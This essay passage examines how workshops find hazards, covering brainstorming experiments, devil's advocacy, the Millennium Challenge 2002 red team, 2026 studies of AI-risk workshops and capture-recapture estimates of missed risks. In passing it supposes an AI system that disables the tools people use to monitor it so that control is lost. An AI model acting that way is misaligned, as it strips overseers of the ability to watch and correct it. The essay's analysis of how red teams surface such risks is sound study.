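To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 students how to reduce unemployment. Some groups of four sat together and some students worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights that showed when another member was talking.

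| Condition | Had to wait for others to finish | Could hear others | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, without earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the number of ideas. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the gap was large and the pattern consistent. People who had to wait did no better when nobody could hear them, which suggests that fear of the other members' criticism was not the main problem. A shortage of time was not the main problem either, since the groups in one room talked for only 73 per cent of the time available. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between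 having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

Fear of judgement can still reduce how many ideas people produce. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, students brainstormed alone. Those who thought judges were listening, or that other students would watch a recording, averaged about 26 ideas per topic, while the rest averaged about 47. A minister's adviser watching from the back of a workshop could have a similar effect, and a promise that participants won't criticise each other wouldn't remove it.

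Sosa objects that experiments like these don't test brainstorming as Osborn designed it. They leave out the advance memo and the trained leader, who was supposed to revive a slow session with prepared questions. They also give four people working separately four times as many minutes to speak as a group gets. Diehl and Stroebe's groups had silences, which weakens the objection about speaking time, but a good leader might have filled those silences with ideas. Osborn had also noticed that participants had to wait to speak, and told them to make notes until their turn came.

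Diehl and Stroebe's students spoke their ideas aloud, but having people write is the practical way to let everyone in a workshop contribute at once. Klein's premortem begins with participants writing on their own, which may partly explain its advantage over brainstorming.

Some hazards, however, are ones people notice only by talking to each other. One participant may know that AI tutors store every mistake a student makes, and another may know what recruiters will pay for. Neither would think of the trade in school records on their own, but together they could reach it in two or three rounds of "yes, and". Osborn's sequence of working alone, then together, then alone again gives participants a chance to find both kinds of hazard.

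## Devil's advocates, real dissenters and red teams

Osborn postponed criticism until the day after a brainstorming session. Organisers who can't bring people back the next day can assign someone to criticise ideas during the session. They might appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view regardless of his or her own beliefs, or a red team, which attacks a plan, system or scenario to expose its weaknesses.

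A devil's advocate has permission to criticize, which other participants may feel they lack. In that role, the engineer in the invented hospital session would have been expected to mention dependence on one supplier. Appointing someone who had never thought of the problem would have helped only if arguing against the plan gave that person or the listeners new ideas.

### Two ways to organise disagreement

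Researchers who study business strategy often compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposed plans from the same data. Suppose the health ministry wants to buy one triage system for all its hospitals. A devil's advocate would explain why the plan is likely to fail, without proposing an alternative. In a dialectical inquiry, a second group would use the same costs and patient numbers to argue for a different plan, such as letting each hospital choose its own system. The debate between the two groups should reveal which assumptions each plan depends on.

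The management researcher Richard Cosier considers the fundamental difference between the two methods to be that devil's advocacy doesn't require an alternative, and he suggests that groups may get the same benefits without one. Devil's advocacy would then take less work. But an alternative may be worth the extra work for people who have just explained how a good future could come about, as it was for the baseball fans Hirt and Markman studied.

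In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that sought consensus. Groups using either method made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. The quality of the assumptions is the measure closest to hazard identification, because a false assumption can do harm, for example when a plan assumes stable prices and the only supplier doubles them.

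The consensus groups, however, were happier with the experience and more willing to work together again and to accept their decisions. An organiser who wants participants to leave with a shared vision may be reluctant to give up these benefits.

It is uncertain whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Charles Schwenk had described earlier results as conflicting.

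Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis more firmly supports including some criticism. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. The traditional alternative in this research is the "expert" approach, in which managers decide based on their staff's analyses and proposals. Participants who receive a finished description of a good 2045, as at the Augmented Intelligence Summit, are in a similar position to those managers, so a devil's advocate would probably help them too.

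### When the critic doesn't mean it

Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who had groups debate traffic congestion, has also studied whether a critic needs to be sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case. The participant learned that two others also favoured a low amount. A third either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

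The researchers wrote all the arguments in advance, and the sincere and assigned dissenters used identical ones. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them and noted which were the participant's own and which paraphrased other people's comments or the case materials.

The assigned devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Participants either knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissent, from someone who holds the opposing view, worked better than all three versions.

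The most surprising result came from the version in which the devil's advocate really agreed with the assigned position. It suggests that an organiser could weaken a sincere critic by calling her a devil's advocate. Suppose a safety researcher at a workshop thinks that people will probably lose control of AI. If the facilitator introduces her as "our devil's advocate for today", the other participants may treat her warning as role-play.

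In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others from the majority's influence.

Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether dissent changes this. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups, all the members had privately chosen the same option, and in others they had not. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. Real differences of opinion did more than the devil's advocate to prevent one-sided searching, and confidence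 helped to explain why.

An assigned critic may therefore do little to restart the search for contrary evidence after a group has explained a good future.

Disagreement can also help a group combine what its members know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member working alone could identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different preferences did better, even when none of them had initially favoured the best candidate.

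The trade in school records has the same structure, because one participant could see it only with another's help. But the researchers had created a correct answer for their groups to find, and a workshop on 2045 has none. Like the brainstorming studies, these experiments didn't count hazards, so they are better evidence for inviting real dissenters than for any estimate of how many extra hazards those dissenters would find.

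Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors asked people privately for their opinions before forming the groups. A workshop organiser could likewise ask each guest in advance how likely they think a good 2045 is, then make sure that every table includes people who disagree.

### A dissenter commands the enemy

The American military gave a real dissenter an official role in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and others working with linked computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and technology would let American forces win quickly.

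The fullest account is Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015). The exercise was set in 2007, with a Blue force of 350 people representing the United States and a Red force of 90 representing a hostile power in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded Red, really believed the new ideas were dangerous. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose him partly because he was "a devious sort of guy".

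Van Riper already had reason to distrust the organisers. In an exercise the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue's commander never knew where they were, but the controllers assumed that future American sensors would have found them. Kokotajlo objected to this kind of convenient fact in the Future of Life Institute's contest. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. It promised Van Riper that the next one would be honest, and Kernan announced publicly that the opposing force could win.

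Blue opened the new exercise with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he attacked first. He launched missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. He kept his aircraft off the radio so Blue wouldn't hear them coming. Within about ten minutes, Red had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

Kernan told the controllers to refloat the fleet. Van Riper (2002) reports in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that the controllers worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue, and ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

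This was one of many such rulings. The table lists some of them, with the reasons that Van Riper recorded.

| What Red did or wanted to do | What the controllers decided | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire on American ships from merchant vessels before play began | Refused | Blue could not adjust its orders during that period |
| Have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft | Refused | The computer handling Blue's deployment had too little memory to stop and change the run |
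| Sink much of the fleet | Reduced the losses to four ships | Blue needed the rest to continue |
| Use chemical weapons if Blue invaded | Refused | It did not fit the character Van Riper was playing; later, the response would have required a higher level of secrecy |
| Defend four disputed islands | Scripted a surrender on two | Blue could not gain enough of an advantage to attack all four |

From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed to clear a route for the landings, the controllers planned to turn off the remaining defences. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and became an adviser. When Blue failed to find his character in the simulation, the controllers supplied the character's location each day until a planned raid killed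 him on 9 August.

Van Riper wrote that most encounters in this period were "built backward" from a conclusion the controllers wanted. This is harmless in a backcasting workshop if everyone understands that the ending is an assumption. But Joint Forces Command was supposed to test whether its ideas would produce that ending.

U.S. Joint Forces Command eventually conceded much of this in its 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The opening describes the exercise as the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far, and doesn't mention any scripting. But in a passage that Zenko quotes, the report says that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

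### What the organisers were testing

The organisers had a serious defence. At a Pentagon briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said that Van Riper had treated the event as a contest when it was mainly an experiment. Joint Forces Command had to examine 11 major concepts and dozens of smaller projects, such as a system that let a commander plan an operation in flight. Real troops were waiting to practise landings, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the troops in the exercise could do neither.

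General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended refloating the ships. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post, reproduces his argument that if someone kills him on the first day, he can do nothing for the next 13 days, or the organisers can revive him and get 13 more days of experiment. This is hard to disagree with, since sending 13,500 people home after ten minutes would have wasted most of the exercise's money.

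Kernan also argued that the attack was unrealistic. Real ships taking part in the landings had to stay in narrow lanes near the American coast. The simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, which put it within sight of Red's shore instead of over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 19 ships, but they don't remove the hazard. According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare recalculated the losses after learning that the simulation had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched weapons. He removed every hit by such weapons, and the total fell by one ship. The recalculation dealt with only one of the faults, so the true losses might still have been much lower.

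The organisers also learned from the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experimentation, told reporters that an intelligence method meant to let Blue "see all, know all" had obviously failed. Blue's commander sensed that an attack was coming, but his staff did not. According to Van Riper, a Blue assessment dated 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be training for simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable American ship, but Blue gave this hazard too little weight.

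The people in the room remembered the sinking even after the ships returned to the map. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, called his defeat a disaster from which everyone had learned, and Zenko reports that Bell later ordered the creation of at least 20 red teams.

The later restrictions are harder to justify. After the refloating, Blue applied what it had learned and fended off further attacks. This could have been the most useful result of the exercise, since it tested a remedy against the people who had found the problem. But the restrictions soon kept Red from fighting freely, so nobody could tell whether Blue had become better at defending itself.

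Most of the reasons for the restrictions concerned computer memory, aircraft schedules and secrecy, and had little to do with whether Red's actions would work in a war. Each restriction may have been reasonable by itself, but together they removed most of the ways the plan could fail.

The same thing can happen in an AI workshop without bad faith. Suppose a red team argues that in 2034 an AI system disables the tools people use to monitor it, and that nobody regains control. The facilitator has planned an afternoon session about education in 2045, so she asks the team to assume that engineers fixed the problem. This assumption lets the session go ahead, but it provides no evidence about whether engineers could fix the problem.

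### What an AI red team would need

Millennium Challenge suggests that a red team needs freedom to act as well as an independent leader. Kernan deliberately picked Van Riper, a critic he considered controversial, but the controllers could still overrule Van Riper and send orders to his staff. An AI workshop's red team should decide for itself which hazards to raise, and the organisers should tell it about any fixed limits beforehand. Kernan complained that Van Riper didn't know about some of the constraints, such as the aircraft schedule. If Van Riper had known about them from the start, he could have planned around them or argued that they would make the test worthless.

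It also helps if the red team did not write the scenario. In 2019, the participants who attacked the Earth 2045 scenario had first spent a day building it. The red team should include people who actually doubt that the future will be good.

Such people have biases of their own. Zenko points out that Van Riper set out to win and to expose ideas he already disliked, and that most popular accounts of the exercise tell his side. He could also be wrong about Blue. He criticised it for spreading almost no propaganda, but the controllers told him afterwards that it had produced a great deal and that nobody had passed it on to Red. De Dreu and Weingart also warn that the benefits of disagreement break down as it becomes more intense. An organiser can allow for these problems by letting others answer the red team in the record, but not delete what it said.

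The second requirement is permission to reject the premise. Cash distinguished between an opposing force, which plays the enemy inside a scenario, and a red team, which attacks the idea being tested. He thought Van Riper had confused the two. The distinction is useful, even if it was unfair to Van Riper, who had been promised a chance to win. In a workshop about a good 2045, someone playing a hostile government is an opposing force. She can cause trouble, but the rules guarantee a good outcome. A red team in Cash's sense could conclude that this version of 2045 would never happen.

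A workshop could use Pace's argument to allow that and still finish on time. The red team explains how the good future fails, and the group writes down the failure. The facilitator then restores the scenario and states what everyone must now assume, for example that engineers discover the damaged monitoring tools within a week. The group can go on to discuss schools in 2045, and readers of its report will know that this future depends on that assumption.

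Like emergency exercises, a red team with this freedom may still miss slow harms, because it will look for the fastest way to break the scenario, as Van Riper did. The organisers could ask the team to describe one failure that takes a day and another that takes a decade.

Finally, the red team needs a record that the organisers cannot edit. After the previous year's exercise, Joint Forces Command issued a press release in Van Riper's name that endorsed a concept he thought had failed. This time he wrote his own report and gave six copies to senior leaders, but got no reply. The public heard about his criticism within weeks only because somebody leaked an email he had sent to colleagues. Kernan told reporters that releasing the report before he had briefed his superiors would be unprofessional.

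A researcher requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024 after a review by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). That was 22 years after the exercise, and Joint Forces Command no longer existed. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), by two wargaming teachers, one of whom served in Van Riper's Red force, says the command's credibility never recovered.

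Few AI workshops involve military secrets, so the red team could keep its own log and publish it with the main report. The log should include each hazard, any decision to set it aside and the reason. Van Riper could document the controllers' interventions because many of them were timestamped emails, but when a facilitator says "let's park that", there is no record unless someone writes it down.

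## Counting the AI risks that workshops find

A red team's log shows which hazards people raised but not how many they missed, because nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause harm. Researchers can find some of the missed hazards by comparing what different groups list under different conditions. Several studies published in 2026 recorded the risks people named in AI workshops. Most of these risks concerned products already in use or close to it, not the world of 2045.

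### Benefits and risks on the same board

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran 15 workshops with 82 people from universities and companies in Cambridge, Oxford and London. They used the first five to design an AI assistant for brainstorming. In the other ten, with 54 people, they compared teams that had the assistant with teams that didn't. Six of these teams considered a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and the other four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants.

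Each team began by listing possible effects of any kind. It then colour-coded them as positive, negative or neutral, added related benefits and risks, and finished with a mitigation for each risk. Nobody had to assume that the product would turn out well or badly. The teams used one of three methods to produce the first list:

- **Futures Wheel:** the team writes a trend in the centre of a page, such as chatbot companions becoming mainstream, and asks what happens next. It repeats the question for each answer until it has three rings of consequences.
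- **Empathy Mapping:** the team picks two people the product would affect, one easy to identify with and one hard, and describes what each sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.
- **Free-form brainstorming:** the team starts with a blank canvas. Only chatbot teams used this method.

The Futures Wheel also has a fixed premise, but only that the product becomes popular, so a team can write "less lonely" and "more lonely" on the same ring. However, an effect goes on the wheel only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. In the invented hospital session, the engineer would have had to persuade eleven other people before her worry about a single supplier could be added.

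| Number listed | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 29 | 68 |
| Chatbot: risks | 80 | 96 |
| Chatbot: mitigations | 54 | 78 |
| Kidney system: benefits | 27 | 33 |
| Kidney system: risks | 42 | 46 |
| Kidney system: mitigations | 29 | 59 |

Govers and colleagues report that the assistant led chatbot teams to produce 48 per cent more "impacts", a term that covers benefits, risks and mitigations. Risks rose by 20 per cent, while benefits more than doubled. For the kidney system, they report a 22 per cent increase in impacts, although their own counts give 41 per cent. Risks for that system rose by about 10 per cent. The headline figures therefore make the assistant look more useful for identifying hazards than it was.

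Without the assistant, the chatbot teams listed nearly three risks for every benefit. By contrast, Newby-Clark's students mentioned almost no problems when they described their own assignments realistically, so people may need less encouragement to find fault with someone else's product. The chatbot teams also knew their job was to assess impacts, and the researchers had shown them how raters would mark their risks.

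All these comparisons rest on very few teams. Each combination of product, method and assistant had only one team, so a single talkative team could have changed the totals a lot.

The number of risks can also be a poor guide to which method works better. For the kidney system, the two Empathy Mapping teams listed 54 risks and the two Futures Wheel teams listed 34. But raters with jobs in law or AI engineering judged the risks in the wheel's first ring more severe (3.95 out of 5) than those from Empathy Mapping (3.30). They also judged risks less plausible the further out they were on the wheel, from an average of 3.79 in the first ring to 2.72 in the third. An organiser who deleted the least plausible entries would tend to lose the hazards that take several steps to develop.

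Chatbot teams with the assistant finished less anxious and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or relative (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97), even though they had listed more risks. They had also listed many more benefits and mitigations, with the mitigations last. Veinott's students similarly regained confidence in a plan once they had thought of solutions, but neither result shows that the solutions would work.

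The instructions also limited which risks the teams could find. Participants had to imagine working for the company and name risks its developers could realistically address. When the assistant generated a new risk, it had to choose from six categories, such as discrimination, malicious use, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. None of the six covered AI escaping human control. The researchers noticed that the assistant's risks mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, while people suggested more risks to society and more that would develop over time.

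### Testing simulated brainstorming against people

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, replaced the people in the first round of brainstorming with language models. They started with five roles, including developer, end user and regulator. A model played each role and named other people whom a chatbot companion might affect, and the process repeated until the list included a parent, a mental health researcher and a clinical pharmacist. The researchers then linked the roles in a network of tight clusters with a few connections between them. Each simulated person received risks from certain neighbours before generating more.

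Zhou and colleagues ranked the results by each role's position in the network. Roles that connected otherwise separate clusters produced the risks rated most novel, averaging 3.48 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for a single model prompted as an expert. The simulated parent's warning about unhealthy reliance on the chatbot scored 5, although the researchers acknowledge that earlier work had described this harm.

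They tested the simulation against 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight of the chatbot workshops. A computer program proposed the closest matches and the researchers checked them by hand. They found a simulated counterpart for 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44 per cent. Because the simulation missed more than half of the risks, people were still needed for breadth on this benchmark. By contrast, a paper that Zhou and colleagues cite, by Fröhling and others from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, is subtitled "AI Agents for Breadth, Experts for Judgment".

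A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that Zhou and colleagues scored only the simulated risks that matched something on the practitioners' list, so a hazard no practitioner had mentioned couldn't improve the score. The benchmark measures how well a system rediscovers known risks, but people who use such a system before a workshop mainly want it to find new ones.

The practitioners' list may also reflect some AI input. At least three of the eight workshops must have had an AI assistant, because only five of Govers and colleagues' chatbot workshops ran without one. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the eight as starting from a blank slate.

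### Changing what people read first

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the simulated risks helped people think of more risks. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, who worked in 11 teams. They randomly assigned five teams to read a report with a sample of the practitioners' risks and six to read one with the same number of simulated risks. All the teams then made a Futures Wheel for the chatbot companion.

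| Average number of risks per team | After the practitioners' list | After the simulated list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All rings | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI safety failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The starting list seems to have changed both how many risks people named and which kinds. The difference was most striking for safety failures. The simulated list began with a chatbot that misses signs that a user is in danger, and the teams that read it named several failures of the AI system. The other teams named none, although their list mentioned hallucinations and outdated training data. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers sorted the risks. They also didn't rate the risks for severity, so the teams that named more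 risks could have included more trivial ones.

This study comes close to testing mandated optimism, but both of its reports consisted of risks, and neither required anyone to accept that chatbot companions had made life better. Govers and colleagues didn't vary the premise either. Their assistant and their three methods differed between teams, but every team was free to imagine good and bad effects.

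A researcher could adapt Zhou and colleagues' design by varying the report that teams read. Some teams would read that chatbot companions had made people happier by 2035, some that they had done serious harm, and some only that they had become common. The task and the method of counting would stay the same. The three reports would also have to be equally detailed, because teams might list loneliness as a risk simply because their report mentioned it, whatever its tone.

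### An optimistic story after a day of threats

Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, asked participants to be optimistic, but only at the end of each workshop. They ran five six-hour workshops with a total of 43 experts in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harmful content and behaviour online. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism.

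Participants began with their own memorable experiences of generative AI, then heard a presentation about the technology. They wrote down changes they expected within a year or two and spent half an hour discussing how attackers might use AI. After a break, they had about 15 minutes to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which AI reduced harm in their field. They read the stories aloud and discussed them for 45 minutes.

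The risks they raised during the day were specific:

- One scammer could supervise a dashboard of chatbots, each conducting a romance with a different victim.
- Offenders had used AI to make new abuse images of a child who was by then an adult.
- Extremists hid fragments of propaganda in AI-generated landscapes, where followers would recognise them but moderators wouldn't.
- Public figures could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.
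- Chatbots designed to be supportive had encouraged people who said they wanted to carry out an attack.

An expert on hate and harassment described a harm that could follow from AI working well. If AI removes the obvious hate speech, human moderators will spend their time on coded and ambiguous posts. Managers will see cheap software catching the worst material and expensive moderators reviewing these posts, and they may lay off the moderators. Someone who assumed that automated moderation had succeeded could have identified the same risk by asking what happened to the moderators.

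The optimistic stories also contained hazards. One began with social platforms as a "dumpster fire" of extremism and harassment and ended with engineers solving the problem together. In another, police used a fake audio recording to convince terrorists with a biological weapon that someone had infiltrated their group. In a third, an avatar of Taylor Swift persuaded an activist to call off a violent attack. Similar software might also persuade people to commit violence, as the experts feared extremists' chatbots would. Participants recognised that some defensive uses of AI raised difficult questions about privacy and other human rights.

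The moderators sometimes asked what might prevent an imagined future from happening. One election expert answered "Collaboration", meaning that organisations would have to work together better than they do. A short question like this lets a group discuss obstacles without abandoning the future it has imagined.

Like participants in Jungk and Müllert's future workshop, these experts discussed threats before they had to be hopeful. Kelley and colleagues report the risks for the whole day, not for each activity, so readers can't tell whether the stories added any. The study also had no group that skipped the stories or wrote them first.

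They acknowledge that the workshops' design may have influenced what people said. Their main finding, that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, matches the agenda, which moved from attackers to successful defence. But the agenda can't fully explain the finding, because some participants had written about both on their cards before either session.

### Harms that appeared after the good results

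All these workshops asked people to think ahead, but some harms are much easier to notice after a system has been in use for a while. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first 12 months of RadPlan, their pseudonym (to protect the hospital's identity) for an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff use the system in 52 sessions. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who work out how to deliver the radiation).

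At first, staff planned treatments 15 per cent faster, the plans were slightly better and people felt more confident. After a few months, though, one experienced doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning without the AI. When the researchers asked a couple of them to plan without it in a workshop, they took longer than they once had.

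Most of this evidence is self-reported by staff, and there was no comparison hospital without RadPlan. It is still a useful warning about timelines that work backwards from a good future. A group could write "AI speeds up cancer treatment" beside the first year, correctly see that every measure had improved, and so move on to the next event without noting the hazard.

One dosimetrist also feared that staff couldn't cope if RadPlan went down for a week. The engineer in the invented hospital session had a similar worry about dependence.

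No one on the staff recognised the whole problem alone. In one discussion, a doctor said that getting help with routine work shouldn't make them lose their instincts. Others argued about whether the hospital could spare time for manual practice, and participants then described near misses they had never connected with fading skills.

A workshop held before the launch could have listed loss of skill as a possible hazard, even without those near misses to draw on. Researchers had already studied the effect in other kinds of work, and Ehsan and colleagues cite evidence that endoscopists got worse at working without AI. Nobody could have known in advance how soon it would show or in whom. An organiser who counted hazards only once, in the second month, might have concluded that RadPlan had very few.

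### Estimating the hazards nobody listed

A method called capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many hazards two groups have missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose group A lists 20 hazards and group B, working separately, lists 15. Six hazards appear on both lists. Group B therefore found 6 of group A's 20, or 30 per cent. If group B was just as likely to find the hazards that group A missed, its 15 hazards are also 30 per cent of the total:

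N = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two groups found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different hazards, so the estimate is that they missed 21.

The estimate of 50 is very uncertain. With five hazards in common it would be 60, and with seven it would be about 43. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 47, with a standard error of about 10. The estimate also depends on which hazards are judged to be the same. A judge who counts "relying too much on the chatbot" and "becoming lonelier" separately might arrive at a much higher total than one who treats them as a match.

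The estimate also depends on the groups being independent, meaning that a hazard's presence on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. A shared premise breaks this assumption. Suppose that 50 hazards really exist, but both groups have to imagine a good 2045 and the premise hides the same 20 from each of them. They are now choosing from the other 30. If they still list 20 and 15 hazards, they will have about 20 × 15 / 30 = 10 in common, and the formula gives:

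N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The groups have found 25 hazards and missed another 25, but the estimate suggests that only five are missing. The overlap is large because the premise pushed both groups towards the same hazards, and the organisers might mistake it for a sign that the search was nearly complete.

Groups with different premises can produce the opposite error. In every row of the table, there are 50 hazards, and the groups list 20 and 15 of them. In the last row, each premise hides a different set of 20 hazards, as might happen if one group imagined success and the other imagined failure.

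| What the premises hide | Expected in common | Estimated total | Actually found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 50 | 29 |
| The same 20 hazards from both groups | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| A different 20 hazards from each group | about 3 | 90 | about 32 |

The groups with different blind spots find the most hazards, but their estimate is far too high, which is a good reason not to judge a workshop by its estimate alone.

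A premise doesn't have to hide anything completely to cause trouble. Let p be group A's chance of listing a particular hazard and q be group B's. For long lists, the estimate will be close to:

N / (1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄ × q̄))

Here N is the true total, p̄ and q̄ are the two groups' average chances of listing a hazard, taken across all hazards, and cov(p, q) is the covariance of those chances, which is positive when the hazards that one group finds easily are also easy for the other. Suppose each group has a 0.6 chance of listing each of 25 obvious hazards and a 0.2 chance of listing each of 25 obscure ones. The averages are both 0.4 and the covariance is 0.04, so the estimate is 50 / (1 + 0.04 / 0.16) = 40. This is ten too low only because some hazards are easier to think of than others.

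That happens in almost any pair of groups, so an estimate from two similar groups is better read as a minimum. A shared profession, reading list or instruction can lower it further. For example, RAND's two groups were both told that existential risk was not the focus. Neither list included loss of control, and this omission would have made the lists look more complete if someone had applied the formula to them.

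The simulated brainstorming has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many distinct risks the simulation produced, which the formula requires. Even with that number, the estimate would probably be too low, because language models learn from what people have already written about AI, and some of the practitioners had help from a language model.
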